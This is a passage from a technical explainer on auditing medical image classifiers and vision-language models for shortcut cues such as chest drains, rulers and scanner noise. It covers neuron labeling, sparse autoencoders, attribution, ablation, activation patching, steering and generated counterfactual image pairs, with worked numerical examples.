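For each neuron, the software collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the parts responsible. A CLIP-type model then turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron:

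*n* = [F(*x*₁) + F(*x*₂) + … + F(*x*ₘ)] / *m*.

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the crops and F is the CLIP model's image encoder. Averaging reduces the influence of details that the crops do not share. The team used 30 crops per neuron for everyday photographs and 20 for skin images.

CLIP represents images and text in the same way, so the auditor can compare *n* with any phrase. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts, such as "irregular border", and one of spurious concepts, such as "ruler visible". The neuron's alignment with each list is

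valid alignment = max over valid *v* of [cos(*v*, *n*) − cos(*e*, *n*)],

spurious alignment = max over spurious *u* of [cos(*u*, *n*) − cos(*e*, *n*)],

where *v* and *u* are the CLIP model's representations of the phrases, *e* is its representation of an empty phrase, and cos is cosine similarity. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler visible", 0.22 to "irregular border" and 0.24 to the empty phrase, and no other phrase fits better. Its spurious alignment is 0.07 and its valid alignment is −0.02, so the auditor flags it. Subtracting the similarity to the empty phrase doesn't change which concept fits best, but it means that a concept counts only if it fits better than no description at all.

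A neuron with no positive alignment responds to something on neither list. These neurons matter most in a search for unsuspected cues, and someone has to look at the images they respond to. Dreyer and colleagues found several such neurons when they examined how a classifier of everyday photographs recognized oxen. The neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appeared in the training pictures of oxen.

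Alignment describes what a neuron responds to, but not whether the model uses that neuron. The software therefore also traces each prediction backward through the network and assigns every neuron a share of it, called relevance. The team records each neuron's highest relevance for a class on the test images. It plots the two alignments against each other and draws more relevant neurons as larger dots, rather than combining relevance and alignment into one score. For the ox class, it leaves out neurons whose relevance never reached 2.8%.

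Relevance is an estimate, so the team also tested the ox classifier on generated pictures that contained the suspected cues but no ox. With one cue per picture, the classifier's ox score separated the generated pictures from real pictures of oxen with an AUROC above 0.98. When the pictures combined several cues, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of them.

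### The melanoma audit

The medical example is an image classifier trained to separate melanoma from other skin lesions in ISIC 2019, a public collection of magnified skin photographs. Dreyer and colleagues labeled its neurons with a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. They took many of the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check lesions for asymmetry, irregular borders, varied color, large diameter and change over time. The spurious concepts included rulers, band-aids, hair, red skin and ink.

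The classifier had learned some real signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, but several neurons matched spurious concepts. Neuron 403 responded to rulers, neuron 508 to blue band-aids and neuron 272 to red skin. Red skin and band-aids had high relevance for the "other" class, while rulers had slightly higher relevance for melanoma. In the test set, no melanoma image had red skin or a band-aid, so either cue was enough to rule out melanoma.

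The team then tried two corrections. It switched off 40 neurons that it had labeled as spurious, out of the 512 in the layer before the output. Separately, it retrained the classifier after removing images with these artifacts and pasting artifacts at random into the remaining ones. Both corrections improved accuracy on images without artifacts, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma.

However, switching off the neurons did little to reduce the classifier's sensitivity to the cues. When the researchers gave images a reddish tint, the classifier's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity to all three artifacts. The cues must therefore also have affected neurons outside the 40.

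The fall in accuracy is also puzzling, because adding red should have made those answers more accurate if red skin counted as evidence for "other". The tint covered both the lesion and the skin around it, so the test shows that the classifier is sensitive to color but does not confirm that it uses red skin as the relevance scores suggested.

Earlier papers had already reported the artifacts on the spurious list, so this audit was not a search for unknown cues. The researchers had trained the classifier with a penalty that makes neurons easier to interpret, so neurons in an ordinary medical model may be harder to label.

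Label accuracy also varies by layer. For classifiers of everyday photographs, the team scored each label by how strongly generated images of the concept activated the neuron, compared with images of the other candidates. In the last block of one network, the labels outscored random ones by 0.36 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the first block they did so by at most 0.10. The noise that Boland and colleagues planted affected a classifier from its earliest layers, so SemanticLens may label neurons least accurately in the layers where scanner noise first has an effect.

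In an audit of a chest X-ray model, the CLIP model that labels the neurons may have learned the same shortcut as the model being audited. If it associates chest drains with pneumothorax, it might label a neuron that responds to drains "pneumothorax" and count it as valid. A radiologist should also check some of the neurons in the valid group.

### Why one neuron may mix several concepts

A neuron is easiest to label when it responds to only one thing. Many researchers explain neurons that respond to several by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features:

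| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Side marker | −1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to drains and enlarged hearts. If most of its top images showed enlarged hearts, an auditor might give it a medical label and miss the drain. The two neurons together still distinguish the features, as long as few features occur in the same image.

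Dreyer and colleagues propose a test for neurons that respond to a mix of themes. They split the images that activate a neuron most strongly into two clusters, average the CLIP representations in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two averages from 1. A value near 0 suggests that the neuron responds to a single theme. By their measures, neurons in vision transformers, a common type of image encoder, were generally less clear than those in convolutional networks such as the melanoma classifier.

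Recent evidence suggests that mixing is less common than many researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known examples. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In a model with the same size and training data but a more recent architecture, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

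A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models can be described concisely and that few of them matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether few neurons matter at a time in 23 open language models. In the four model families where every neuron is available for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged, but a larger number per token. In one family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An auditor might therefore have too many neurons to read, even if each one is easy to understand.

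Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. The paper examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention the name. Labels based on the images that most activate a neuron can likewise miss a simple effect on the output.

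In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviors in language models that had been trained further. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Developers often adapt medical VLMs from general ones, so a similar comparison might show what the medical training changed.

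None of this evidence comes from medical models, so it does not show that a medical encoder's neurons are easy to interpret. It is still a reason to examine neurons first, because doing so requires no additional training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When neurons do mix concepts, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can try to separate them. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. The encoder turns the activation *a* into a longer list *h*, with one number per feature:

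*h* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*).

*E* is a table of weights, *b* contains one offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

*â* = *Dh* + *c*,

where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature and *c* is a constant. Training minimizes

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …).

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second penalizes active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use fewer of them, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Training also has to limit the lengths of the columns of *D* or include them in the penalty. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making *h* smaller and *D* larger, without changing the reconstruction.

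In the two-neuron example, suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table and uses them in both *E* and *D*. All three offsets are −0.28 and *c* is zero. An image with only a drain has activation (0.8, 0.6). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, 0.28 and −0.8. After the offset and ReLU, *h* is (0.72, 0, 0), so only the drain feature is active. The rebuilt activation is about (0.58, 0.43), and with *λ* = 0.1 the loss is 0.078 + 0.072 = 0.15.

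An image with a drain and an enlarged heart has activation (1.6, 0), because the two features cancel out in neuron 2. The autoencoder gives *h* = (1, 1, 0) and recovers both features exactly. But an image with a drain and a side marker has activation (−0.2, 0.6). The three products are 0.20, −0.52 and 0.20. The offset makes them all negative, so the autoencoder detects neither feature. The model may therefore encode a drain signal even when the autoencoder detects no drain feature.

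In the first example the drain was fully present, but its feature reached only 0.72. The penalty tends to cause this kind of shrinkage. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) reduced it by using an encoder that computes separately which features are active and how strong they are, and by applying the penalty only to the first computation.

Another solution replaces the penalty with a top-*k* rule, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1 and no offsets, the drain image gives *h* = (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. But an image with both a drain and an enlarged heart would lose one of those two features, so some versions fix only the average number of active features per image across a batch.

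### Medical autoencoders

Researchers have applied these methods to several kinds of medical model. Abdulaal and colleagues built SAE-Rad on RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray encoder from the swap tests, which summarizes each image in 768 numbers. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used the final output of MedCLIP's image encoder. Bouzid and colleagues examined the middle of MAIRA-2's language model, and theirs is the only one of the five autoencoders applied inside a complete generative VLM.

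*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two image encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using CT and MRI slices. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to examine a chest X-ray classifier built on BiomedCLIP. Transcoders are a variant of sparse autoencoders that predict one set of activations from another instead of reconstructing their own input.

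All five teams looked for interpretable features, and each found some that an auditor would want to examine, but none tested whether a feature was a shortcut.

| Work | Model and layer | Training data | Check on the labels | Features to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad (Abdulaal and colleagues) | RAD-DINO image encoder, final summary | 239,931 chest radiographs (MIMIC-CXR) | Generated images for two features; quality of reports | Pacemakers, dialysis catheters |
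| MedSAE (Renzulli and colleagues) | MedCLIP image encoder, last layer | Chest radiographs (CheXpert) | MedGemma picks images that match the label | Four of 21 labels mention devices |
| MAIRA-2 autoencoder (Bouzid and colleagues) | Language model, layer 15 | 158,555 chest X-ray studies (MIMIC-CXR) | GPT-4o predicts from text where the feature is active | Lines, tubes, pacemakers |
| Wesp and colleagues | BiomedParse and DINOv3 image encoders | About 624,000 CT and MRI slices (TotalSegmentator) | MedGemma picks the true label from five | Type of scan, patient demographics |
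| CXR-LanIC (Tang and colleagues) | BiomedCLIP classifier, layer before the output | 205,845 chest radiographs (MIMIC-CXR) | Only planned | 400 device and 500 artifact patterns |

MedSAE has 8,192 features, about 16 of which are active for a typical image. Renzulli and colleagues measured the correlation *ρ* between each feature and 14 labels from the CheXpert collection, then calculated how evenly a feature's correlations were spread across the labels:

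*p*ⱼ = |*ρ*ⱼ| / (|*ρ*₁| + … + |*ρ*₁₄|),

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₄ log₂ *p*₁₄).

A feature linked to a single label has an *H* of 0, and one linked equally to all 14 labels has an *H* of 3.81. The average *H* was 2.25 for the autoencoder's features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own neurons. These values correspond to an even spread over 4.8 and 5.2 labels, respectively, so the autoencoder separated the labels only slightly better.

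The autoencoder's features were easier to name than MedCLIP's neurons. MedGemma labeled each feature from its top images, then used only the label to pick out matching images from a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. For the autoencoder, 21 distinct labels scored about 70% or more, compared with two for MedCLIP's neurons. One label that scored 73% describes a severe pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place". An auditor would flag this label because it combines a disease with its possible treatment, although the paper presents all 21 as evidence of medically meaningful features.

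The label does not show whether the feature responds to the collapsed lung, the tubes or both. MedGemma may have mentioned tubes because they were common in the top images, even if the feature does not depend on them. To find out, an auditor could compare the feature's activation on images showing only a collapsed lung, only tubes, both and neither.

### How the labels can hide a shortcut

Abdulaal and colleagues used a language model to label each feature from radiologists' reports on the images that activated it most strongly. If a feature responds to drains, its label may be a guess, because these reports mention both the drain and the pneumothorax. If it responds to scanner noise, the reports may not mention the noise. Their method, SAE-Rad, still found features for some visual details with little bearing on the diagnosis, including piercings and images with black and white reversed.

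The team tested two features, one labeled as pacemakers and the other as enlarged hearts, using a diffusion model that generates a radiograph from RAD-DINO's summary of an image. Raising a feature added the corresponding finding to the generated radiograph, and lowering it removed the finding. This supports the two labels but does not show that any diagnosis relies on the features.

The MAIRA-2 autoencoder depends even more on text. Bouzid and colleagues kept most of the text but only the last token for each image. Because they doubted that GPT-4o could read radiographs reliably, they gave it only text, both when it labeled the features and when it tested the labels on new examples. They scored the labels with F1.

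Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The feature for chest tubes scored 0.96, which makes it a good starting point for a drain audit. But its label describes sentences about tubes, and the feature may not respond to a tube in the image when the text doesn't mention it. A feature for a purely visual cue could easily be among the many poorly labeled ones.

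Wesp and colleagues gave MedGemma the images together with recorded facts such as scan type, body part and patient demographics. These records may help an auditor identify a cue that is hard to see. A second copy of MedGemma then chose the true label from five candidates. It chose correctly for 170 of 250 DINOv3 features and 141 of 250 BiomedParse features, where guessing would give 50. But it saw the same images as the first copy, so the test does not show that the labels fit new images. The team had also selected the 250 features that seemed most likely to have a single meaning. The data excluded patients with disease, so they cannot show which features are linked to a diagnosis.

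The same study warns against judging an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds activations. Autoencoders trained on a version of BiomedParse with random weights explained up to 91.5% of the variation in its activations, compared with up to 94.1% for the trained encoder. But features from the random version classified anatomy with an AUROC of at most 0.65, while the trained encoder's best configuration retained about 90% of that encoder's original AUROC of 0.907.

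Tang and colleagues came closest to sorting features as an auditor would. They trained 100 transcoders with 15,000 features each, then reduced the 1.5 million candidates to 5,000 patterns. Of these, 18% belonged to the device and artifact categories. A simple classifier then selected 20 to 50 patterns for each of five findings. The paper does not report how many of the selected patterns were devices or artifacts, a count that would be a useful first result for a shortcut audit.

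Some of the filters could also remove shortcuts. The team discarded features that were active in more than half of the images, which would exclude a feature for a hospital's main scanner. It also favored features related to the diagnoses, so it may have removed the irrelevant cues that an auditor wants to find. The transcoders received each patient's report along with the image, whereas the original classifier received only the image, so a pattern may reflect words in the report.

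### From thousands of features to a short list

An auditor should begin with every feature, including those without a good label, and rank them by a simple measure such as correlation with the disease label. In the Munich collection, excluding the cases with air on both sides, a feature that responded only to drains would have a correlation of 0.59 with pneumothorax. A feature that detected 60% of the collapsed lungs and gave false alarms in 5% of the controls would have a correlation of 0.61. A shortcut can therefore rank about as high as a real sign of disease, so the auditor cannot distinguish them by rank alone.

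Some features will also rank high by chance. If an auditor tests 8,192 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold, about 410 will appear linked to the disease. With 2,800 independent images, the Bonferroni correction raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.04 to 0.09. The auditor should then repeat the ranking on other patients.

The auditor can expose some cues before anyone names the features by repeating the ranking among images from each scanner, ward and year. If a feature is strongly linked to pneumothorax overall but not among images from the same scanner, it may be responding to the scanner. Where relevance scores are available, they help the auditor prioritize the features that seem to influence the diagnosis.

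Next, the auditor labels the high-ranking features automatically, preferably from the images, the reports and the recorded facts separately. If these labels disagree, for example if the label from the reports is "pneumothorax" but the label from the images is "tube", the feature needs review. The auditor should test each label on new images and flag any that refers to a device, an annotation, positioning, image quality or a patient characteristic. High-ranking features that still have no reliable label should also be flagged, because an unsuspected shortcut may be among them. An AI agent can also score features for spuriousness, as in the worked audit described later.

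A radiologist then reviews the flagged features, ideally before seeing the automatic labels. The images that activate a feature most show only extreme cases, so the review should also include images with moderate and low activation. The most informative images are those where activation does not match the diagnosis, such as high activation in a healthy patient. A radiographer or medical physicist should join the review for cues such as sharpness and noise, which a radiologist may not recognize.

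At two minutes per feature, reviewing all 8,192 would take 273 hours, while reviewing a short list of 200 would take less than seven. The auditor should add a random sample of features that neither the ranking nor the automatic labels flagged, to estimate how many shortcuts the triage misses. One cue may be split across several features, or appear in different features when the auditor retrains the autoencoder, so the auditor should group similar features before deciding which to test.

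## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

Probes and autoencoders can show that a model's activations contain information about a chest drain, but not that the model's pneumothorax answer depends on the drain. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what linear probes could read with what affected the answer in an image encoder trained to count black shapes. The encoder has one token for each image patch and a summary token from which it computes the answer. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing this token with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only in the last layers. Replacing a token that covered a shape could change the answer in the middle layers, even though probes read the count from these tokens poorly there. In the last layers,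 probes read the count from them with over 90% accuracy, but replacing them had no effect.

Although the team tested only 20 pairs of artificial images, an auditor should not assume that the layer where a probe works best is the layer that matters. The auditor needs an intervention to find out what the model relies on.

### From attribution to copied activations

The cheapest method, attribution, only estimates the effect of a change. It multiplies a feature's strength in an image, *h*, by the gradient *g*, which is how fast the model's pneumothorax score rises as the feature gets stronger:

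attribution = *h* × *g*.

Attribution leaves the image, the question and all the activations unchanged. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the attribution of every feature at a layer, so the auditor can screen thousands of features at once. The attributions of random features of similar strength show how large an attribution can be by chance.

Attribution assumes that the score changes linearly with each feature. Suppose a model gives pneumothorax a probability of 99.3%, which is a log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], of 5. If the drain feature contributes 2.8 of that 5, removing it lowers the probability by 9.3 percentage points. Attribution calculated on the probability predicts a drop of only 1.9 points, because the probability curve is almost flat near 100%. Using log-odds avoids this error, but the model's layers can also respond nonlinearly. *Agentic Large Language Models*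 (2026) recommends using a similar estimate to find candidates and then confirming them with exact interventions.

Removing the feature is an exact intervention. The auditor takes a radiograph with a drain and subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation *a*:

*a*′ = *a* − *hd*,

where *d* is the feature's direction. The image, the question, the weights and the rest of that layer's activation stay fixed, while the later layers recompute their activations. If the pneumothorax score falls, the model may have been using the drain. But damaging the activation in any way might also lower the score, so the auditor also removes a random feature of equal size, which should have little effect. Removing a medically valid feature, such as one for the visible edge of a collapsed lung, should lower the score. If it doesn't, the test may be unable to detect reliance at all.

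Adding the feature tests whether its presence is enough to change the answer for a patient without a drain. The auditor adds *td* to the activation, where *t* is the feature's typical strength in images that show a drain, while holding the same things fixed and using the same two controls.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the rest of the model adds their activations and subtracts 2.2 to get the log-odds of pneumothorax. The drain feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a typical strength of 2. A radiograph with neither a drain nor a collapsed lung has activation (0.8, −0.6), so its drain score is 0.

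| Change | New activation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, −0.6) | −2.0 | 12% |
| Add drain feature, 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.0, 1.0) | 0.8 | 69% |
| Add random feature, 2 × (0.6, −0.8) | (2.0, −2.2) | −2.4 | 8% |
| Add lung-edge feature, 2 × (1, 0) | (2.8, −0.6) | 0.0 | 50% |

The drain feature raises the probability more than the sign of the disease does, while the random feature slightly lowers it. A real audit would repeat this test with many patients and many random features. Attribution would not have shown the effect in this radiograph, because a feature with a strength of 0 has an attribution of 0. In an image where the drain feature has a strength of 2, its attribution would be 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, which is exactly the effect of removing it because this imaginary model is linear.

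The last method copies an activation from one patient's run into another's. It is usually the strongest of the four, because the model itself produced the copied values. The auditor runs the model on one radiograph with a drain and one without, then replaces part of the activation from the second run with the same part from the first. The second patient's image, the question and the rest of the activation stay fixed. Copying the whole layer would reproduce the first patient's answer, so the auditor copies only the strength of the drain feature, or only the tokens that cover the drain. Both patients should have the same pneumothorax status. As a control, the auditor copies from another patient without a drain, which should change little.

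The effect of copying activations depends on which tokens are copied. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine general-purpose VLMs on pairs of images such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Copying only the last token's activation, the usual method for language models, left 90 to 98% of the answers unchanged. Copying the text tokens changed at most 2%. In three larger models, copying only the image tokens had the same effect as copying all tokens. An auditor who tried only the last token could wrongly conclude that a layer had no influence. The best layers to test depend on the model. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced failures in combining image and text to the middle and late layers of generative models, and to the final summary of the input in contrastive models.

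*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that every layer and position needs its own run. The smaller MedGemma has 34 layers and 256 image tokens, so testing each token at each layer would take 8,704 extra runs per pair of radiographs. Screening by attribution first makes the task manageable.

### A feature that changes answers when the wording changes

If the suspected cue is in the question, the auditor can keep the radiograph fixed and compare the model's answers to two wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this in PSF-Med, a set of 26,850 questions about chest radiographs from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote paraphrases, and another model kept the 92,856 that should have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for any radiograph. A third model made the same decision in 91.6% of a sample of cases, so some paraphrases may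 still differ in meaning from the original.

A model that changes its answers less often isn't necessarily better at reading radiographs. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma changed its answer to 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for the 4-billion version. But when a blank image replaced the radiograph, the larger model still gave the same answer to 85.0% of the questions, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency may therefore come from ignoring the image.

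To find out what caused the changes, the researchers selected 158 clear cases in the smaller model. They passed the activations at layer 17 through a sparse autoencoder and compared the features for the two wordings. Feature 3818 often changed the most. It responded to formal language rather than to a particular word. Its strength was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?", 68 for "Any evidence of X here?" and 23 for "Big heart?" The model tended to answer no when the feature was strong.

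The intervention subtracted only the change in this feature between the original question and the paraphrase:

*a*′ = *a*(paraphrase) − [*h*(paraphrase) − *h*(original)] × *d*.

The 45% recovery mentioned earlier is an average. In 43 of the 158 cases, the intervention recovered less than a quarter of the shift between yes and no, mostly because the feature had changed little. The intervention moved the balance between yes and no by an average of 1.31 units across the 158 cases, and by only 0.03 in another 158 cases where the model had answered consistently.

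The team then removed the feature's contribution from every question and compared the result with three alternatives.

| Change to MedGemma-4B | Questions with a changed answer (%) | Accuracy (%) | Same answer with a blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Remove a random feature of similar strength | 15.4 | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Remove Feature 3818 | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 |
| Rewrite questions in one standard form | 12.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 |
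| Remove Feature 3818 and rewrite questions | 9.2 | 76.1 | 62.4 |

The random control makes this good evidence that MedGemma relies on the feature. Five other features also predicted changed answers, but removing all five together reduced the rate only to 14.1%, so prediction alone does not show that the model relies on a feature. Removing Feature 3818 also lowered the rate on the Spanish images, from 42.4% to 33.8%. The paper gives different starting rates for the same model in other analyses, so the relative reductions are more informative than the absolute rates.

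Rewriting the questions achieved two thirds of the reduction with less than half the loss in accuracy, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The intervention was more useful for diagnosing the problem than for correcting it.

The autoencoder came from a public set trained on a general Gemma model, not on MedGemma. This does not undermine the removal result, because the researchers changed MedGemma's own activations and measured its own answers, but it limits what the search could find. The autoencoder may well have features for formal language but none for chest drains or scanner noise, which the medical training may have added. It left only 0.54% of the variation in the activations unexplained, but it could still miss a cue present in few images, because such a cue accounts for little variation. Finding no drain feature would therefore be weak evidence that MedGemma does not encode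 drains. An auditor looking for image shortcuts should train the autoencoder on MedGemma's activations for radiographs.

### Steering three models that write reports

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, studied three VLMs that write chest X-ray reports (RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne) and trained autoencoders on each model's own activations. They aimed to reduce errors rather than find shortcuts. At each of four layers, they chose the 500 or so features whose activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They removed each feature in turn while the model wrote reports on 100 radiographs, and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic grader.

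If removing a feature reduced errors, the team put it on a list to suppress. If removing it increased errors, the feature went on a list to boost. While the model wrote new reports, the software set the first group to zero and doubled the second:

*a*′ = *a* + *α*(*Dh*′ − *Dh*).

Here *h* and *h*′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, *D* is the autoencoder's table of directions, and *α* scales the change. Adding only this difference preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder cannot rebuild.

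Steering made RadVLM miss fewer findings but invent more. These are the error counts for 3,314 test radiographs:

| Error | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Invented finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

Missed findings fell by 8% and invented findings rose by 21%, yet the GREEN score improved from 27.7 to 28.8. GREEN is the number of correct findings divided by the total number of correct findings and errors. A report with five correct findings and five errors therefore scores 50%. If steering recovers one missed finding and invents two others, the report has six of each and still scores 50%, but a hospital worried about false alarms would consider it worse. GREEN scores also rose for LLaVA-Rad, from 28.5 to 31.4, and for CheXOne,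 from 22.3 to 24.9.

On a second collection, from Indiana, the steered RadVLM missed 850 fewer findings and invented 223 more, so total errors fell. In one case, the original report had correctly described a catheter and an otherwise normal chest, but the steered model added a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), neither of which was there.

Removing individual features also had mixed effects. Removing Feature 1925 at layer 16 added 0.37 missed findings per report but reduced wrong locations by 0.08. Of the 500 features tested at that layer, 80 reduced invented findings but increased missed ones when removed individually. An auditor who removes a drain feature should therefore check for new errors of every kind, as well as whether the false pneumothoraces disappear.

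Feature 31611, the most relevant to shortcuts, was most active when RadVLM described catheters and leads, and removing it reduced invented findings by 0.16 per report. Descriptions of devices may lead the model to report diseases that are absent, or the model may invent the devices. The count of invented findings doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The screen also made about 8,000 comparisons (500 features, four layers and four types of error) on only 100 radiographs, so some of the largest effects probably arose by chance. Results on the test set confirmed the benefit of steering with many features at once, but not the role of each feature.

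### Generated pairs that differ in one cue

Internal interventions depend on having the right direction for the drain. Editing the radiograph requires neither that direction nor access to the model's activations. The ideal test uses a pair of images that differ only in the suspected cue.

Pérez-García and colleagues edited images to remove the pneumothorax but keep the drain. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced 628 more. A classifier trained on a collection where such images were rare was 93.3% accurate on the real test set and 17.9% accurate on the edited images. A second classifier, which had learned to outline both drains and pneumothoraces, was 93.7% accurate on the real images and 81.7% accurate on the edited ones. Traces of the editing would probably have misled the second classifier too, so they are unlikely to explain most of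 the first classifier's failure.

A generator can change more than the auditor requested. *RoentMod* added one finding at a time to normal radiographs, and the scores for other findings rose in all four models tested. For most requested findings, radiologists found that the generator had also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50% of the images, so some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart were correct and not evidence of a shortcut. The radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but the team did not mix in real radiographs for comparison, and a realistic image can still contain changes the auditor didn't request.

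Independent models offer another check on edited images. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applied three other classifiers to generated tissue images, and their predictions moved in the intended direction. This is evidence that the edits worked as intended, but classifiers can share a shortcut, so their agreement can't replace a pathologist's review.

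Edited pairs also make activation copying more precise, because both runs use images of the same patient. *V-SEAM* (2025) edited single objects or attributes in general images, then copied activations between the runs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrupted the image tokens with noise, restored one component at a time, and divided the effect of each restoration by the total effect of the noise. An auditor can calculate the same ratio for an erased drain. If erasing the drain lowers the log-odds of pneumothorax by 2.0, and restoring only the drain feature raises them by 1.5, about 75% of the drain's effect passes through that feature.

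### Letting the classifier show what matters

A generated pair can also reveal cues that nobody suspected. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such pairs to audit five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. A journal published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The team included the three researchers who had edited side markers in COVID-19 radiographs.

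For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to turn a photograph into two similar versions, one the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. They discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Comparing two generated versions, instead of an original and an edited one, reduced the risk of mistaking a general effect of the generator for a cue the classifier used. Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which, and described every difference in their own words. Together they reviewed thousands of images.

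Darker pigment in the lesion, a sign dermatologists also use, was the most common difference for every classifier. But the pairs also differed in hair, skin texture and the color of the surrounding skin. For one classifier, a pinker background distinguished the two versions in at least 42% of the pairs. These counts don't measure how strongly a cue affected the answer, and a subtle change that the dermatologists overlooked could still have a large effect.

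Such pairs often differ in several ways at once, so DeGrave and colleagues tested color separately by shifting only the color of 20,260 real photographs. Making the images pinker moved the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, toward benign and that of another, Scanoma, toward malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change in any classifier's output was a drop of 0.17, for DeepDerm.

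Skin tone and lighting were harder to separate because the generator had mixed them. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could represent either. A classifier that relies on either cue could treat patients with dark skin unfairly, but each would need a different correction.

Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar method for eye photographs and chest radiographs. Both methods are useful for finding unknown cues. Once auditors have identified a cue, a controlled edit shows more clearly whether the model uses it.

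### Why an intervention can mislead

A large enough push can change any answer by producing activations that never occur in normal use. In the report-writing models, the best values of *α* were between 0.2 and 0.5, and stronger steering made the reports incoherent. The auditor should keep a feature within the range seen in real images and increase it in small steps. An effect that appears only beyond that range is not evidence of a shortcut. The auditor should also compare the size of the push with that of the whole activation, which in RadVLM grew from 31 at layer 8 to 1,412 at layer 35.

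Setting a feature to zero can also put the model in an abnormal state. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found feature 1925 active somewhere in all 9,951 reports they checked, so removing it throughout a report created a condition that none of those reports contained. For such features, substituting the average strength in patients without the cue is safer. Replacing the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction adds another disturbance. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that this made the results of their control experiments 2.4 times as variable as when they changed only the feature of interest.

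If removing one feature has no effect, the model may still use the cue, because the same information can reach the answer by another route. This probably happened when switching off 40 neurons barely reduced the melanoma classifier's sensitivity to artifacts. The auditor should remove the cue from all relevant tokens and from several layers, then train a new probe to check whether the cue is still readable. If it is, the test hasn't ruled out that the model relies on it. If erasing the drain from the image changes the answer but removing the drain feature from the model doesn't, the auditor has probably left some of the drain information in the model.

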